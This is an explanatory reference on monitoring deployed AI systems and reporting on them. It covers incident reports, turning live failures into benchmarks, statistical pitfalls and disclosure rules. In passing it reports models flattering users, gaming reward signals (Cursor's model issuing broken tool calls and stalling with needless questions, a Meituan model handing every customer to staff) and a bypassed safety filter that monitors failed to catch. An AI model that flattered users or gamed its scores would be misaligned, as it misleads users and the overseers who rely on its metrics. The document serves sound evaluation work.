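Some users ran their own monitoring. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), her main finding was that the tool had moved from reading files before acting to editing them straight away.

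This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Cherny disputed part of it, replying that a display change had removed the visible reasoning from the saved files, which probably distorted the analysis. The audit also dated a 67% fall in reasoning depth to late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed. Anthropic's report therefore supports Laurenzo's complaint that Claude Code had become worse, but it does not confirm this estimate.

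### Why the same remedy would not have worked each time

Neither OpenAI's offline tests nor its A/B test measured sycophancy, so more test cases would not have helped. The company needed a new measure and could have built one at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Anthropic may already have had suitable test questions for detecting the serving faults, but it needed to run enough of them on the servers that customers were using and keep each server's results separate. Adding a measure of some other quality would not have made a fault in 0.8% of requests easier to detect.

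Detecting the three Claude Code faults required testing the whole product, including its default settings, its system prompt and its behavior when a user returns after a break. More thorough testing of the models through the API would have missed all three.

User complaints prompted all three investigations, but the complaints alone did not identify the harmful line in Claude Code's system prompt. Offline evaluations identified it four days after the line was released.

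### What these reports cannot show

Incident reports don't show how often offline tests catch harmful changes. A company that publishes three reports about harmful changes that passed its tests may have made only three harmful changes and caught none of them, or it may have made 300 and stopped 297 before release.

Incident reports also cover only failures that somebody noticed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five steps before a harm appears in a public database: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database must pick up the report. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each step, only about 3% would reach the database.

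Quiet failures are the least likely to reach an incident report. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes faults in which a service returns a response that looks normal and passes every standard health check, but fails at the user's task. Flattery and broken code annoyed large groups of vocal users, many of them programmers. But if the meeting assistant leaves one decision in 500 out of its notes, the people who rely on the notes may never find out.

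Collecting more reports does not remove this selection. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 487 public records of incidents involving AI agents. A generative system itself acted in 336 of them, and somebody suffered actual harm in 81 of those (24%). Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raised the share to 40%.

The figure depends on what people choose to publish. Of all 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or reports of security weaknesses, and only five of those involved actual harm. The other 202 are attacks seen in real use or failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved actual harm.

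Harm occurred in 54% of the registry's records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to autonomy, because the two groups have different mixes of demonstrations and real events, and nobody knows how many systems of each kind were running without incident.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to file confidential incident reports with a US programme run by NASA. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns that people should not generally use these reports to determine distributions or trends, but says they can be very effective for identifying hazards. Most of them come without an investigation, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports are better in that respect. But the two companies investigated themselves and chose what to publish, whereas a pilot has no control over what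 other witnesses report.

Companies' explanations can also change. Four days after the April update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The post did not mention the expert testers' doubts or the lack of sycophancy tests, both of which OpenAI disclosed three days later.

Anthropic's account of Claude Code's decline changed too. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first implied nothing was wrong, then said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit, and only later acknowledged the three mistakes. Some users suspected the real cause was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denies deliberately degrading its models.

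Outsiders have few ways to settle such disputes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays a user's claim that the length limits stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. It also reports complaints that Claude Code hands tasks to a smaller model more often than people expect, a practice Anthropic's report does not discuss.

Independent measurements do not necessarily help. Nolan reports that a security firm's chief executive told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article does not explain the method. It also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. These rates are nearly the same, and they do not show what happened to Claude Code in March.

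A company's complete internal record is more informative than a few published cases. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap may be because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Invalid model output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe AI incidents examined closely, and users often have to report this kind of failure themselves.

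These percentages show how engineers learned of known incidents, but not how often the services failed, because Microsoft withheld the underlying counts and the study gives no figure for total use. The database also covers only problems in running services, so it cannot show how many faulty changes the company's tests stopped before release.

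## Feeding live failures back into the benchmark

After an incident, a team can turn the failure into a test that every later version has to pass. Without such a test, the same fault could return unnoticed. Zhong and colleagues report that Webex periodically adds reviewed cases from live use to its benchmark. But adding failures also changes what the benchmark measures. A team that overlooks this can conclude that the system got worse when the test only got harder, or that a fix worked when the system passed the rerun by luck.

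### From a complaint to a test

The team first has to sort complaints into groups that may share a cause, and many complaints will fit no group. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an assistant at NVIDIA that received 495 thumbs-down ratings. Engineers traced 26 of them to the router, which had, for example, sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the holiday component instead of the company policy component. They estimated that about 16 more came from faulty rewording of users' questions. The engineers then had two faults to fix, but over 90% of the complaints fell into neither group.

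Once the tests exist, groups of related cases are also useful for tracking quality. *CASPER* (2026) argues for this approach because one failed case may not indicate a real decline, and an overall average can hide a decline. For the meeting assistant, a group might contain ten meetings in which somebody changes a deadline halfway through.

A reviewer then has to decide whether each case is really a failure. At Meituan, language models do this work. Jiang and colleagues describe two conversations about refunds. In the first, which looked like a failure, the customer was annoyed, the agent never gave the refund's status, and the screen showed an order from the wrong merchant. After a 26-minute inspection, the models judged the agent's behaviour correct, because it had no order number and company policy then allowed it only to ask the customer to pick an order. In the second, the customer pointed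 out that the agent had the wrong order, and the agent presented the same order again. The models confirmed that this was a failure.

The reviewer also has to find the faulty component. In the second conversation, the order lookup tool kept returning the wrong order, so retraining the model might not have solved the problem. Jiang and colleagues rerun a failure where they can, changing only the model, the instructions or the tools. If that does not isolate the cause, they record it as unknown.

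To make a test from a confirmed failure, the team saves the input, writes a reference answer and decides what counts as a pass. Saving the user's request is not enough for an agent, because its tools may respond differently on the next run. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a method that runs new code at chosen points of a recorded run and supplies the recorded responses everywhere else. Tests made this way from six recorded failures caught the original faults and accepted the fixes.

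The reference answer needs a human check, especially if a model drafts it from the faulty output. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured a similar problem in ordinary software. The researchers planted 60,780 faults in 145 past code changes and had language models write tests for the changed code. For 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, the tests required the faulty behaviour, so they would fail if a developer later corrected the fault.

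*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the collected failures whenever the model, prompts, search method or main document collection changes. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) keeps a second set of cases that the system already handles well, so that engineers notice if a fix for one failure breaks something else.

### A lower score from an unchanged system

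On the 114 meetings in the Webex benchmark, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy averages 0.58. As an illustration, suppose the team adds 50 difficult meetings from live use, on which the same model averages 0.45. The new average is

(114 × 0.58 + 50 × 0.45) ÷ 164 = 0.54

The score falls from 0.58 to 0.54 although the model hasn't changed. If a new version then scores 0.57 on the larger set, a chart would show a decline from 0.58, even though the new version scores three points higher than the old one on the same meetings.

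Added failures can also favour one version over another. Suppose versions A and B of the meeting assistant each leave out a decision in 10% of meetings, including 3% in which both do. Only A is in live use, so the team collects only A's failures. If those failures recur on every run, A fails all the new cases and B fails 30% of them. B looks far better, although the two are equally reliable. The meetings in which only B fails are missing from the set because no user has seen B's notes.

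### Cases that improve on their own

Some of A's failures will not recur. A low score is partly due to bad luck, such as an unusually poor run or a harsh score from the judge, and that luck is unlikely to repeat in full. Cases that a team picks for their low scores therefore tend to score higher the next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the correlation between two independent scores of the same case. A reliability of 1 means that scores repeat exactly, and 0 means that they are pure chance. The 254 meetings that Cisco's rule nominated had an average quality score of 1.58. For illustration, assume that all meetings average 4.0 and that reliability is 0.7. The expected second score of the nominated meetings is

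4.0 + 0.7 × (1.58 − 4.0) = 2.31

If the team changed a prompt between the two scorings, the rise of 0.73 would look like a success even if the change did nothing. The team can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old version on the nominated cases and comparing the new version's score with the old version's second score.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used a control of this kind. When a check flagged an agent's run, the agent went back to the last step at which it had gathered facts and tried again. This rescued 45% of the failures, while the control, simply resampling, rescued 16%. Without the control, Dubey would have credited the repair with rescues that a second attempt alone could have achieved.

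Choosing the best of several fixes creates the opposite problem, because the winner's score is partly good luck. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system that responds to an alarm by generating several possible fixes and testing them on a fixed set of cases (50 in their example). If five fixes each had a true success rate of 80%, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 86% on average. The system then tests the winner again on a small share of live traffic. They state that their results for an insurance company are invented for illustration, so the paper does not show how well the process works.

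### Keeping the scores comparable

A team can avoid most of these errors by dividing the benchmark into parts and reporting a separate score for each.

| Part | How cases enter | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen anchor set | The team chooses them once and leaves them unchanged | Comparing versions over months |
| Nominated failures | Complaints and alerts, after review | Checking whether known faults have returned |
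| Random live cases | A fresh draw in each period | Estimating how often the current version fails |
| Held-out cases | The team hides some cases of each kind from developers | Checking whether a fix works beyond the cases that developers saw |

Whenever the cases or reference answers change, the team should give the set a new version number and run the current system on both versions. In the earlier example, the team would report that the same model scored 0.58 on version 1 and 0.54 on version 2, so readers could see that the drop came from the added meetings.

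Developers who can see a meeting the system failed on can adjust the prompt until that meeting passes, but this is only weak evidence that the fix works on other meetings. If the team has collected 20 meetings with changed deadlines, it could give developers 10 to work with and use the other 10 to check the fix.

A benchmark also takes longer to run as it grows. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data. Its benchmark of 519 questions takes about three hours to run. They used 287 past runs to choose smaller sets of questions and tested those sets on 287 later runs. A fixed set of 200 questions, spread evenly from easy to hard, predicted the full score with an average error of 1.4 percentage points. Meta adopted fixed sets partly because they let engineers see which individual answers have changed.

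She and Lin also tried a different shortcut, reusing old results for questions that the agent usually passed or usually failed. When this left about 39% of the questions to run, the average error was 4.6 points, compared with 1.8 for a random sample of about the same size. The method counts a question that the agent passes 85% of the time as a certain pass, so it misses some failures. A team should be wary of dropping old cases just because the system nearly always passes them.

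She and Lin measured errors in scores and rankings, but not how many harmful changes the smaller sets would miss. A rare failure may appear in only one or two of the 519 questions, so a team should run all of its nominated failures even if it shortens the rest of the benchmark.

### Testing the feedback path itself

A well-organised benchmark is of limited use if serious failures never reach it. A team can test whether they do by planting faults. In a copy of the service, it could delete a decision from each of 100 summaries, mix the altered summaries with ordinary ones, and record how many the feedback process flags for the benchmark and how long that takes. The reviewers must not know which summaries the team altered.

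*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses this design for AI agents. The researchers planted faults in tool calls, model calls, safety filters and messages between agents, and removed the labels before diagnosis. Providing a matching fault-free run for comparison raised detection of one fault, a request too long for the model, by up to 55 percentage points, but did not solve the problem of detecting a bypassed safety filter. Success at detecting one type of planted fault is therefore weak evidence of success at detecting another.

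Planted faults can also be easier to detect than natural ones. In Dubey's example runs, a lightweight monitor raised an alarm one step after each planted fault. On natural failures, the monitors caught only one of three fabrications and ranked failed runs no higher than healthy ones. Three fabrications are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the contrast is a good reason to model planted faults on confirmed live failures.

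Dubey also measured a model judge on a labelled sample. It caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy steps, whereas an earlier analysis had assumed 90% and 2%. A team that plans its feedback path around assumed rates could overestimate its judge in the same way.

How quickly a team detects a fault depends on how often the fault occurs and how often people report it. Suppose a fault affects 1% of 2,178 meetings a month, or about 22, and one affected user in 20 complains. The team then receives about one complaint a month. If it waits for a third complaint before investigating, it will start after nearly three months on average.

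The team can review every nomination to measure how many are not real failures. To measure how many real failures it missed, it has to review a random sample of the cases it did not nominate.

For an illustration, take the 2,178 Webex meetings and 254 nominations, and invent the review results. Reviewers find that 200 of the 254 nominations are real failures, or 79%. They then check 200 of the other 1,924 meetings at random and find ten failures, or 5%. This gives

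missed failures ≈ 0.05 × 1,924 ≈ 96

recall ≈ 200 ÷ (200 + 96) ≈ 68%

With only ten failures in the random sample, the 95% interval for recall (the share of failures caught) runs from about 54% to 79%. The team would also learn what the ten missed failures have in common and could change the nomination rule to catch similar ones.

The most important question is whether the refreshed benchmark catches later harmful changes that the old one would have missed. To find out, the team could run three sets on each new release: the old set, the old set plus 50 nominated cases, and the old set plus 50 random cases. The third set is necessary because a larger benchmark may catch more simply by being larger. After enough releases, the team could count the confirmed faults and false alarms from each set.

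*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that adding new tests is useful. AI coding agents carried out chains of requests on the same software, and each request came with new tests that the agents could not see. In 1,251 cases, a change broke existing behaviour and caused an earlier test to fail. Tests from previous requests failed in 1,111 of these cases, and only the original software's tests failed in 126. A team that kept only the original tests could have missed many of these faults. However, the added tests covered features the agents had just built, so the result does not show that tests based on live failures would be equally useful.

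### How Meituan separates live and offline inspection

Jiang and colleagues use live failures to train their customer-service model and keep those failures out of its test set. They inspect live and simulated conversations using the same procedure, but no case appears in both inspections, and each inspection has its own denominator.

In live use, a language model ranks conversations by how suspicious they look. Inspecting all of them fully is too expensive, so the system selects the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones, and some that look harmless or belong to rare types. The reported rate is confirmed failures divided by all conversations in the period. Conversations that the system did not inspect or could not classify still count in the denominator, so the rate is a lower bound on the true failure rate as long as the confirmed failures are real. Because the mix of conversations also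 changes, the team uses this rate for monitoring, not for comparing versions.

The team compares versions by inspecting conversations from 559 simulated cases. It generates these cases from the company's current policy and freezes them, so each version starts from the same situations. The last version had 11 confirmed failures, or 1.97%. When the policy changes, the company generates a new test, and Jiang and colleagues warn that scores from different tests do not provide a controlled comparison.

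The separation prevents the model from training on its own test cases, but it does not correct for failures that the inspection misses. The sample of harmless-looking conversations could help estimate the inspection's recall, provided the team recorded each conversation's chance of selection. Jiang and colleagues do not report recall, or how often the system correctly identifies the faulty component. Their study therefore measures the results of the whole process over five rounds of training better than it does the feedback path. Even those results do not isolate the effect of training, because engineers also changed the software around the model between versions.

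### When live signals also train the model

Live failures and ratings are useful training data, but a team that trains on ratings can no longer treat higher ratings as independent evidence that the system has improved. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users is an example.

Separating training cases from test cases is necessary but may not be enough. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta used separate conversations for training and offline evaluation, but relied in both on reward models, which predict the answers that people will prefer. On conversations from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version of the chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but on internal conversations only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the share of users who engaged barely changed, and engagement among those users fell by 2.9%.

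The new test conversations could not expose the problem by themselves, because the chatbot had learned in training to produce replies that the scorer rated highly. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sources, as a warning. The 65% threshold is based mainly on one bad version out of eight, so it is a rule of thumb at best.

Scorers can also become outdated. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with human preferences on 72.5% of pairs from that month, but on only 55.8% of pairs from November. Guessing would give 50% in either month. A team that refreshes its test cases but keeps an old scorer may therefore benefit little from the new cases.

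Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' interactions into training signals and can release a new version of its model every five hours. According to daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken tool calls and to postpone edits by asking unnecessary questions. If Cursor releases a version every five hours, a three-hour benchmark like Meta's would take up more than half of that time, and a one-week A/B test could span more than 30 versions.

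Meta found that thumbs-up ratings can create the opposite bias. A model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users often left an early question unrated and then approved the final answer. Adding more ratings would not remove either bias.

A team therefore needs at least one measure that is not used in training and that the model cannot improve by avoiding work. Meituan's engineers tried one training method that lowered the rate of confirmed failures to 1.88%, slightly better than the released version's rate. But the resulting model passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, because it handed customers to human staff in its first reply.

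## Reporting parts that are deployed but not benchmarked

Companies often deploy parts of an AI system, such as the feedback path in Webex, without publishing a controlled measurement of them. Anyone who describes such a system in a research paper, a file for a regulator or a system card (a developer's account of a new model's tests and risks) has to decide what to say about those parts. Existing rules contain detailed advice on benchmark scores and some on live data, but very little on deployed components that have no benchmark.

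### Rules for benchmark scores

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmarking language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft tells evaluators to state their uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising.

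That advice would improve most benchmark papers, but it covers only offline results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the gap between benchmark scores and what happens in deployment.

A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), is even narrower. It covers automated evaluations but not how to interpret the results. A company could follow both documents without ever mentioning its live feedback path.

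Two later NIST documents, both first public drafts, may fill part of the gap. In July 2026, NIST published templates for the documents that companies release about their AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, describes a four-stage method for designing assessments of real-world impact.

Better guidance on what to disclose would be useful to many organizations besides NIST. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most existing regulations and governance frameworks say little about rigorous reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes general principles for developers, governments and independent evaluators, whose interests and disclosure habits differ.

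### The obstacles that NIST recorded

NIST's AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues on monitoring deployed systems, records obstacles that practitioners and earlier papers identified. It does not set a standard, and one workshop participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Because no agreed practice exists, a company that says it monitors its product "according to best practice" tells readers very little.

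Most of the obstacles still leave something that a company can honestly report. The right-hand column below is an addition to NIST's findings.

| Obstacle | Example in the NIST report | What a company can still report |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answers | Correct labels arrive late, cost too much or never arrive | That it has not measured correctness |
| Burden on users | People ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy people answer | The response rate |
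| Privacy | Activity logs may hold personal data that a company cannot share without consent | Totals for large groups, and which users it left out |
| Secrecy | Much of the relevant information is proprietary | Ranges in place of exact totals |
| Cost | Customers may not pay for monitoring as an extra feature | The share of traffic that it examined |
| Divided knowledge | Developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information | Which company holds the rest |

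Two of the three workshops behind NIST's report were by invitation, and the organisers quote participants anonymously and nearly word for word. The participants' accounts show that people in the field run into these problems, but not how many companies face each one.

### The European monitoring duty and its dates

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or built into medical devices. An ordinary meeting assistant probably would not count as high-risk.

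According to *EU AI Act · Article 72*, a plain-language guide from Agent Liability EU, the provider must monitor the system's performance once it is live, collect data on its real-world operation and use what it learns in risk management. Article 72 does not require a control group, and it has no special wording for a component that the provider has never benchmarked.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed both the paperwork and the timetable. The monitoring system must still follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The public may never see the plan, because that documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that certify products. The amendment removed the European Commission's power to impose a single template for the plan and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by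 2 September 2027. This gives providers flexibility but may make it harder for regulators to compare companies' plans.

The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But it did not postpone the separate chapter of the Act that contains Article 72. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date remained 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring duty as in force since that day for AI in certain regulated products.

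On that reading, some providers already have to monitor systems against requirements that will not apply until 2028. That reading is hard to reconcile with another amended provision, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems that reached the market before the postponed dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Until the Commission or a court clarifies this, providers cannot be sure whether the monitoring duty already applies to them.

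### Clinical studies, conference papers and system cards

Medicine has a better way to report on the stage between a benchmark and a full trial. DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system to help with real patients. Authors who follow it name the version of the system and refer readers to its results in earlier offline studies. They also report how much people used the system, how far they agreed with it, what errors occurred, and what the developers changed during the study.

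None of this requires a control group, so authors can use the guideline to report live evidence that cannot support a causal claim. The list of changes is especially useful. If Cisco had published one with its thumbs-up figures, readers would at least know which product changes coincided with the rise.

Conferences on applied AI mostly ask for evidence that people use a system and benefit from it. In the late 2010s, the applied track of KDD, a data-mining conference, asked that papers on deployed systems quantify performance after launch. IAAI, a conference on AI applications, has asked for measurable benefits and enough time in real use to report on the experience. A rise in ratings after launch could probably meet either requirement. These rules encourage authors to report live figures but not to run experiments.

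Developers largely decide what goes into a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported both an offline sycophancy score and a live result, which is more than most benchmark papers offer, but it gave the live result only as relative decreases, without the starting rates. Cards also tend to describe a model, whereas the faults in Claude Code came from the default settings, memory and instructions around the model.

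### Matching the report to the realism of the test

The most detailed proposal is in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. The survey sorts tests into five levels of realism and argues that a test's level limits what authors may claim.

| Level | Test | What a good result supports |
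|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions about logs, incidents or procedures | The agent writes plausible text about operations |
| 2 | Replay with a score for each tool call | It looks for useful evidence in a sensible order |
| 3 | Sandbox, where changes affect only a simulation | Its proposed changes pass checks in a controlled copy |
| 4 | Running test system with planted faults | It copes with incomplete and changing data |
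| 5 | Limited release with a fixed trigger for undoing the change | It can act within limits and recover from a bad change |

At every level of agent authority, authors should describe the data, the tools available to the agent, its budget, the checks on its actions, the record of what it did and its robustness to changed conditions. They should report more when the agent has more authority. For example, they should report how well an agent reverses its own changes if it edits a live network, but they don't need to if it only reads logs.

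Bilal and colleagues also want authors to report rare safety events as counts with their denominators, and they use an invented example to show why. An agent makes 40 test changes, 20 harmful and 20 harmless, then reverses 18 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. Its overall reversal rate is 50%, but a perfect agent would also score 50%, as would a coin-tossing agent on average. Only the separate rates, 90% and 10%, show that the agent can tell harmful changes from harmless ones. With 20 harmful changes, the 95% interval for the 90% rate runs from about 68% to 99%.

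Their other useful rule is that researchers should say they cannot estimate a measure when their study lacks what they would need to calculate it, such as an agreed right answer. They also warn against crediting one component with another's record. In RCACopilot, a system for diagnosing cloud failures, the part that collects data has been in production for longer than the language model that predicts the cause. Describing the whole system as "in production for years" would be misleading, because that is true only of the data collection.

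The levels are a proposal drawn from a literature review, and the survey does not test whether they improve reporting. They also rank tests, so ordinary use does not qualify a feature for the fifth level. A feature that a million people use every day may never have gone through a limited release with a trigger for undoing it.

| Rule or practice | Offline results | Live results | Parts in use without a controlled measurement |
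|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's benchmark draft | Yes | No | No |
| NAAIMES | Yes, except interpretation | No | No |
| Rao and colleagues | No | Obstacles only | Obstacles only |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, for high-risk systems | No specific rule |
| DECIDE-AI | By reference to earlier studies | Yes | Partly, through use, errors and changes |
| KDD and IAAI | Left largely to authors | Yes, for deployed systems | No specific rule |
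| System cards | Yes | Sometimes | At the developer's discretion |
| Bilal and colleagues | Yes | Yes, up to a limited release | Partly, by reporting what authors cannot estimate |

### A form for each component

The form below combines these rules and is original to this reference. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it. A company would fill it in once for each component that could change what users receive.

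| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What has the company done with it? | Yes or no for each of: built, in use, monitored, benchmarked, tested by live experiment |
| What exactly ran? | Version, dates and share of traffic |
| What do the figures count? | Numerator, denominator, exclusions and, for voluntary feedback, the response rate |
| Who can check the data? | Anyone, an outside auditor, a regulator or only the company |
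| Which claims follow? | The strongest claim that the figures support, and the nearest one that they do not |

The five entries in the first row are separate because none implies another. For example, a team can benchmark a model without releasing it, or release a feature without monitoring it.

A report should explain why a field is empty. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, which collect published evaluations of AI models, treat every absent field as a claim that nobody has made. That is fair when outsiders compile the record, since they cannot know why a number is missing. A company does know, so it should write "not measured" or "measured but withheld", because readers would draw very different conclusions from the two.

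### The form filled in for Webex

Cisco has built all four of the components below. "Not stated" means that Zhong and colleagues do not give the information with their results.

| Component | In use | Monitored | Benchmarked | Live experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and prompts that write the notes | Yes, version not stated | Yes, through ratings | Yes, in a pipeline that mirrors the product | None reported |
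| Transcription | Yes | Yes, through quality scores | None reported | None reported |
| Feedback path | Yes | Not stated | None reported | None reported |
| Release check that uses the benchmark | Not stated | Not stated | None reported | None reported |

The remaining questions need a separate answer for each set of figures.

| | Benchmark of summaries | Ratings of notes | Transcript scores |
|---|---|---|---|
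| Version and period | Three named models, fixed prompts | Two months, version not stated | 30 days, version not stated |
| Share of traffic | None, because no customer received the summaries | Not stated | Not stated |
| Denominator | 114 meetings | Number of ratings and response rate not stated | 2,178 meetings |
| Who can check | Anyone for 92 meetings, only Cisco for 22 | Only Cisco | Only Cisco |
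| Claim that follows | gpt-5.1 covered the most listed facts on these meetings | Approval rose among people who gave ratings | 254 of these meetings met the rule for difficult transcripts |
| Claim that does not follow | Customers would prefer gpt-5.1 | A better product caused the rise | 254 customers received bad notes |

The completed form shows that the feedback path, which the paper presents as an important part of the system, has the least evidence behind it. Cisco could provide some of the missing evidence with little effort by reporting how many cases were nominated and how many were accepted.

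GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a first draft of the benchmark's reference lists, and the same two models later judged the summaries. If both tend to miss a certain kind of detail, it could be absent from the lists and also go unnoticed in the scoring.

A paper does not have to print both tables. Two sentences would be enough for the ratings: "Among users who rated their notes, approval rose from about 69% to 81% in two months, but we do not disclose the number of ratings, the response rate or the version in use. We did not assign users at random and do not know why approval rose."

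### Leave it out, describe it, or give the numbers?

A company could leave unbenchmarked parts out of its report, describe them without numbers, or give live numbers and label them as operational evidence.

Leaving out parts that are deployed but not benchmarked prevents readers from mistaking a popular feature for a proven one, but it can hide a serious fault, such as the unreliable judge in Dell's live monitoring. Leaving them out would be even worse in a regulator's file. A file limited to benchmarked models would not have mentioned the serving software that caused Claude's faults in August 2025.

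A description without numbers suits the Webex feedback path, but such a description can be so vague that it is almost impossible to get wrong. A company could truthfully say "We actively monitor quality" whether it examines a random sample every day or glances at a dashboard once a month. The description therefore has to include what the company does not know, for example that it has never measured how many failures its monitoring misses.

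Reports sometimes need to include a number to make a point. For example, readers can tell that LinkedIn's ratio of dismissals to applications can miss a serious fault only because the company also published its model judge's figures. The case for publishing the Webex ratings is weaker, because they suggest a success that they cannot establish. Labeling them "operational evidence" may not stop readers from inferring that success. The rules above are not based on any test of whether readers pay attention to such labels.

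The best policy combines the second and third rules. A company should describe every part in use that could affect the results, and report a live number only alongside its denominator, the period it covers and how cases came to be counted. If the company can't provide these details, it should say so instead. The Webex paper could then keep its count of difficult transcripts once it explained how the 2,178 meetings were chosen, but it should drop the ratings until Cisco discloses roughly how many people gave them.

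Evidence of harm is worth publishing even when nobody knows how often the harm occurs. Three reports that an assistant invented a drug dose establish that this failure can happen, whereas praise from three users establishes little about the assistant's overall quality.

The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. A research paper can be brief about components that don't affect its argument. A system card should cover the product people use, including the settings and filters around the model. A regulator needs the numbers even when they are hard to interpret, because it can ask for the records behind them.

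### Objections from companies, and from their critics

Companies may object that the form would reveal trade secrets, such as how many customers use a feature. In most cases, a range would protect the secret and still help the reader. Suppose Cisco disclosed only that it received between 1,000 and 10,000 ratings in each month it compared. The margin of sampling error on a rise from 69% to 81% would then be at most 3.8 points, so chance alone could hardly explain the rise. With 100 ratings a month, the margin would be 11.9 points, almost as large as the rise. A range would therefore help readers judge whether a change could be due to chance, though it would not remove the bias from users who don't leave ratings.

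Regulators can see more than the public. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to the systems it supervises, order companies to keep records on them and appoint outside auditors. These systems include many assistants built by the company that made the underlying model. EU law also allows fines for false or misleading answers and protects business secrets when the AI Office opens its files to others. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to withhold a number from the AI Office, even if it is a fair reason to leave it out of a paper.

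Privacy is a stronger objection, because even totals can reveal information about individuals. Suppose a company reports 810 approvals among 1,000 ratings, and elsewhere 802 among 990 for all customers except one. Subtracting shows that the missing customer gave ten ratings, eight of them positive. Minimum group sizes prevent this only if the company also applies them to the differences between its tables. Rao and colleagues cite a similar risk in incident reports, where times and details of an AI agent's activity can help identify its user. Some live evidence should stay unpublished for this reason, and the company can note on the form that it withheld it.

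An outside auditor could check such evidence without publishing it. *Audit Cards* recommends that auditors report their main claims and justify each one, and it treats their level and type of access as context that readers need. An auditor who sees only a summary table can confirm its arithmetic, but would need to draw a random sample from the raw logs to confirm that the table describes real use. Even with the logs, an auditor cannot recover what the company never recorded. Audits also become outdated quickly, and participants in NIST's workshops complained that outside evaluations are often one-off events.

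Cost matters most to small companies. The expensive part of reporting is new measurement, which a company can reserve for components that could do serious harm. For other components it can write "not measured" at no cost, and most of the form covers facts that a team should already have, such as the version and the dates. In European law, the amended Act similarly lets smaller companies file simplified technical documentation.

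A harder objection from critics of the industry is that a company can fill in every field truthfully and still mislead by choosing what to report. If a company tracks 20 independent live measures and none has really changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant rise by luck. The company could publish only that measure, with a correct denominator and a complete form, and readers would learn nothing about the other 19.

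The remedy is for the company to publish, before a release, which live measures it will report, when it will report them, and how it will count each one. Anyone could then see if the company left out a promised figure. The company could also publish forecasts, as OpenAI did when it registered predicted failure rates before looking at the live results.

A weakness of advance commitment is that products and measuring tools change. OpenAI said it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 after it had altered the simulation. A company that changes its method should run the old and new versions side by side for one period and publish both results. If it cannot, it should mark the forecast as unchecked and keep it on the list, because dropping awkward forecasts would be no better than choosing which figures to report after seeing the results.
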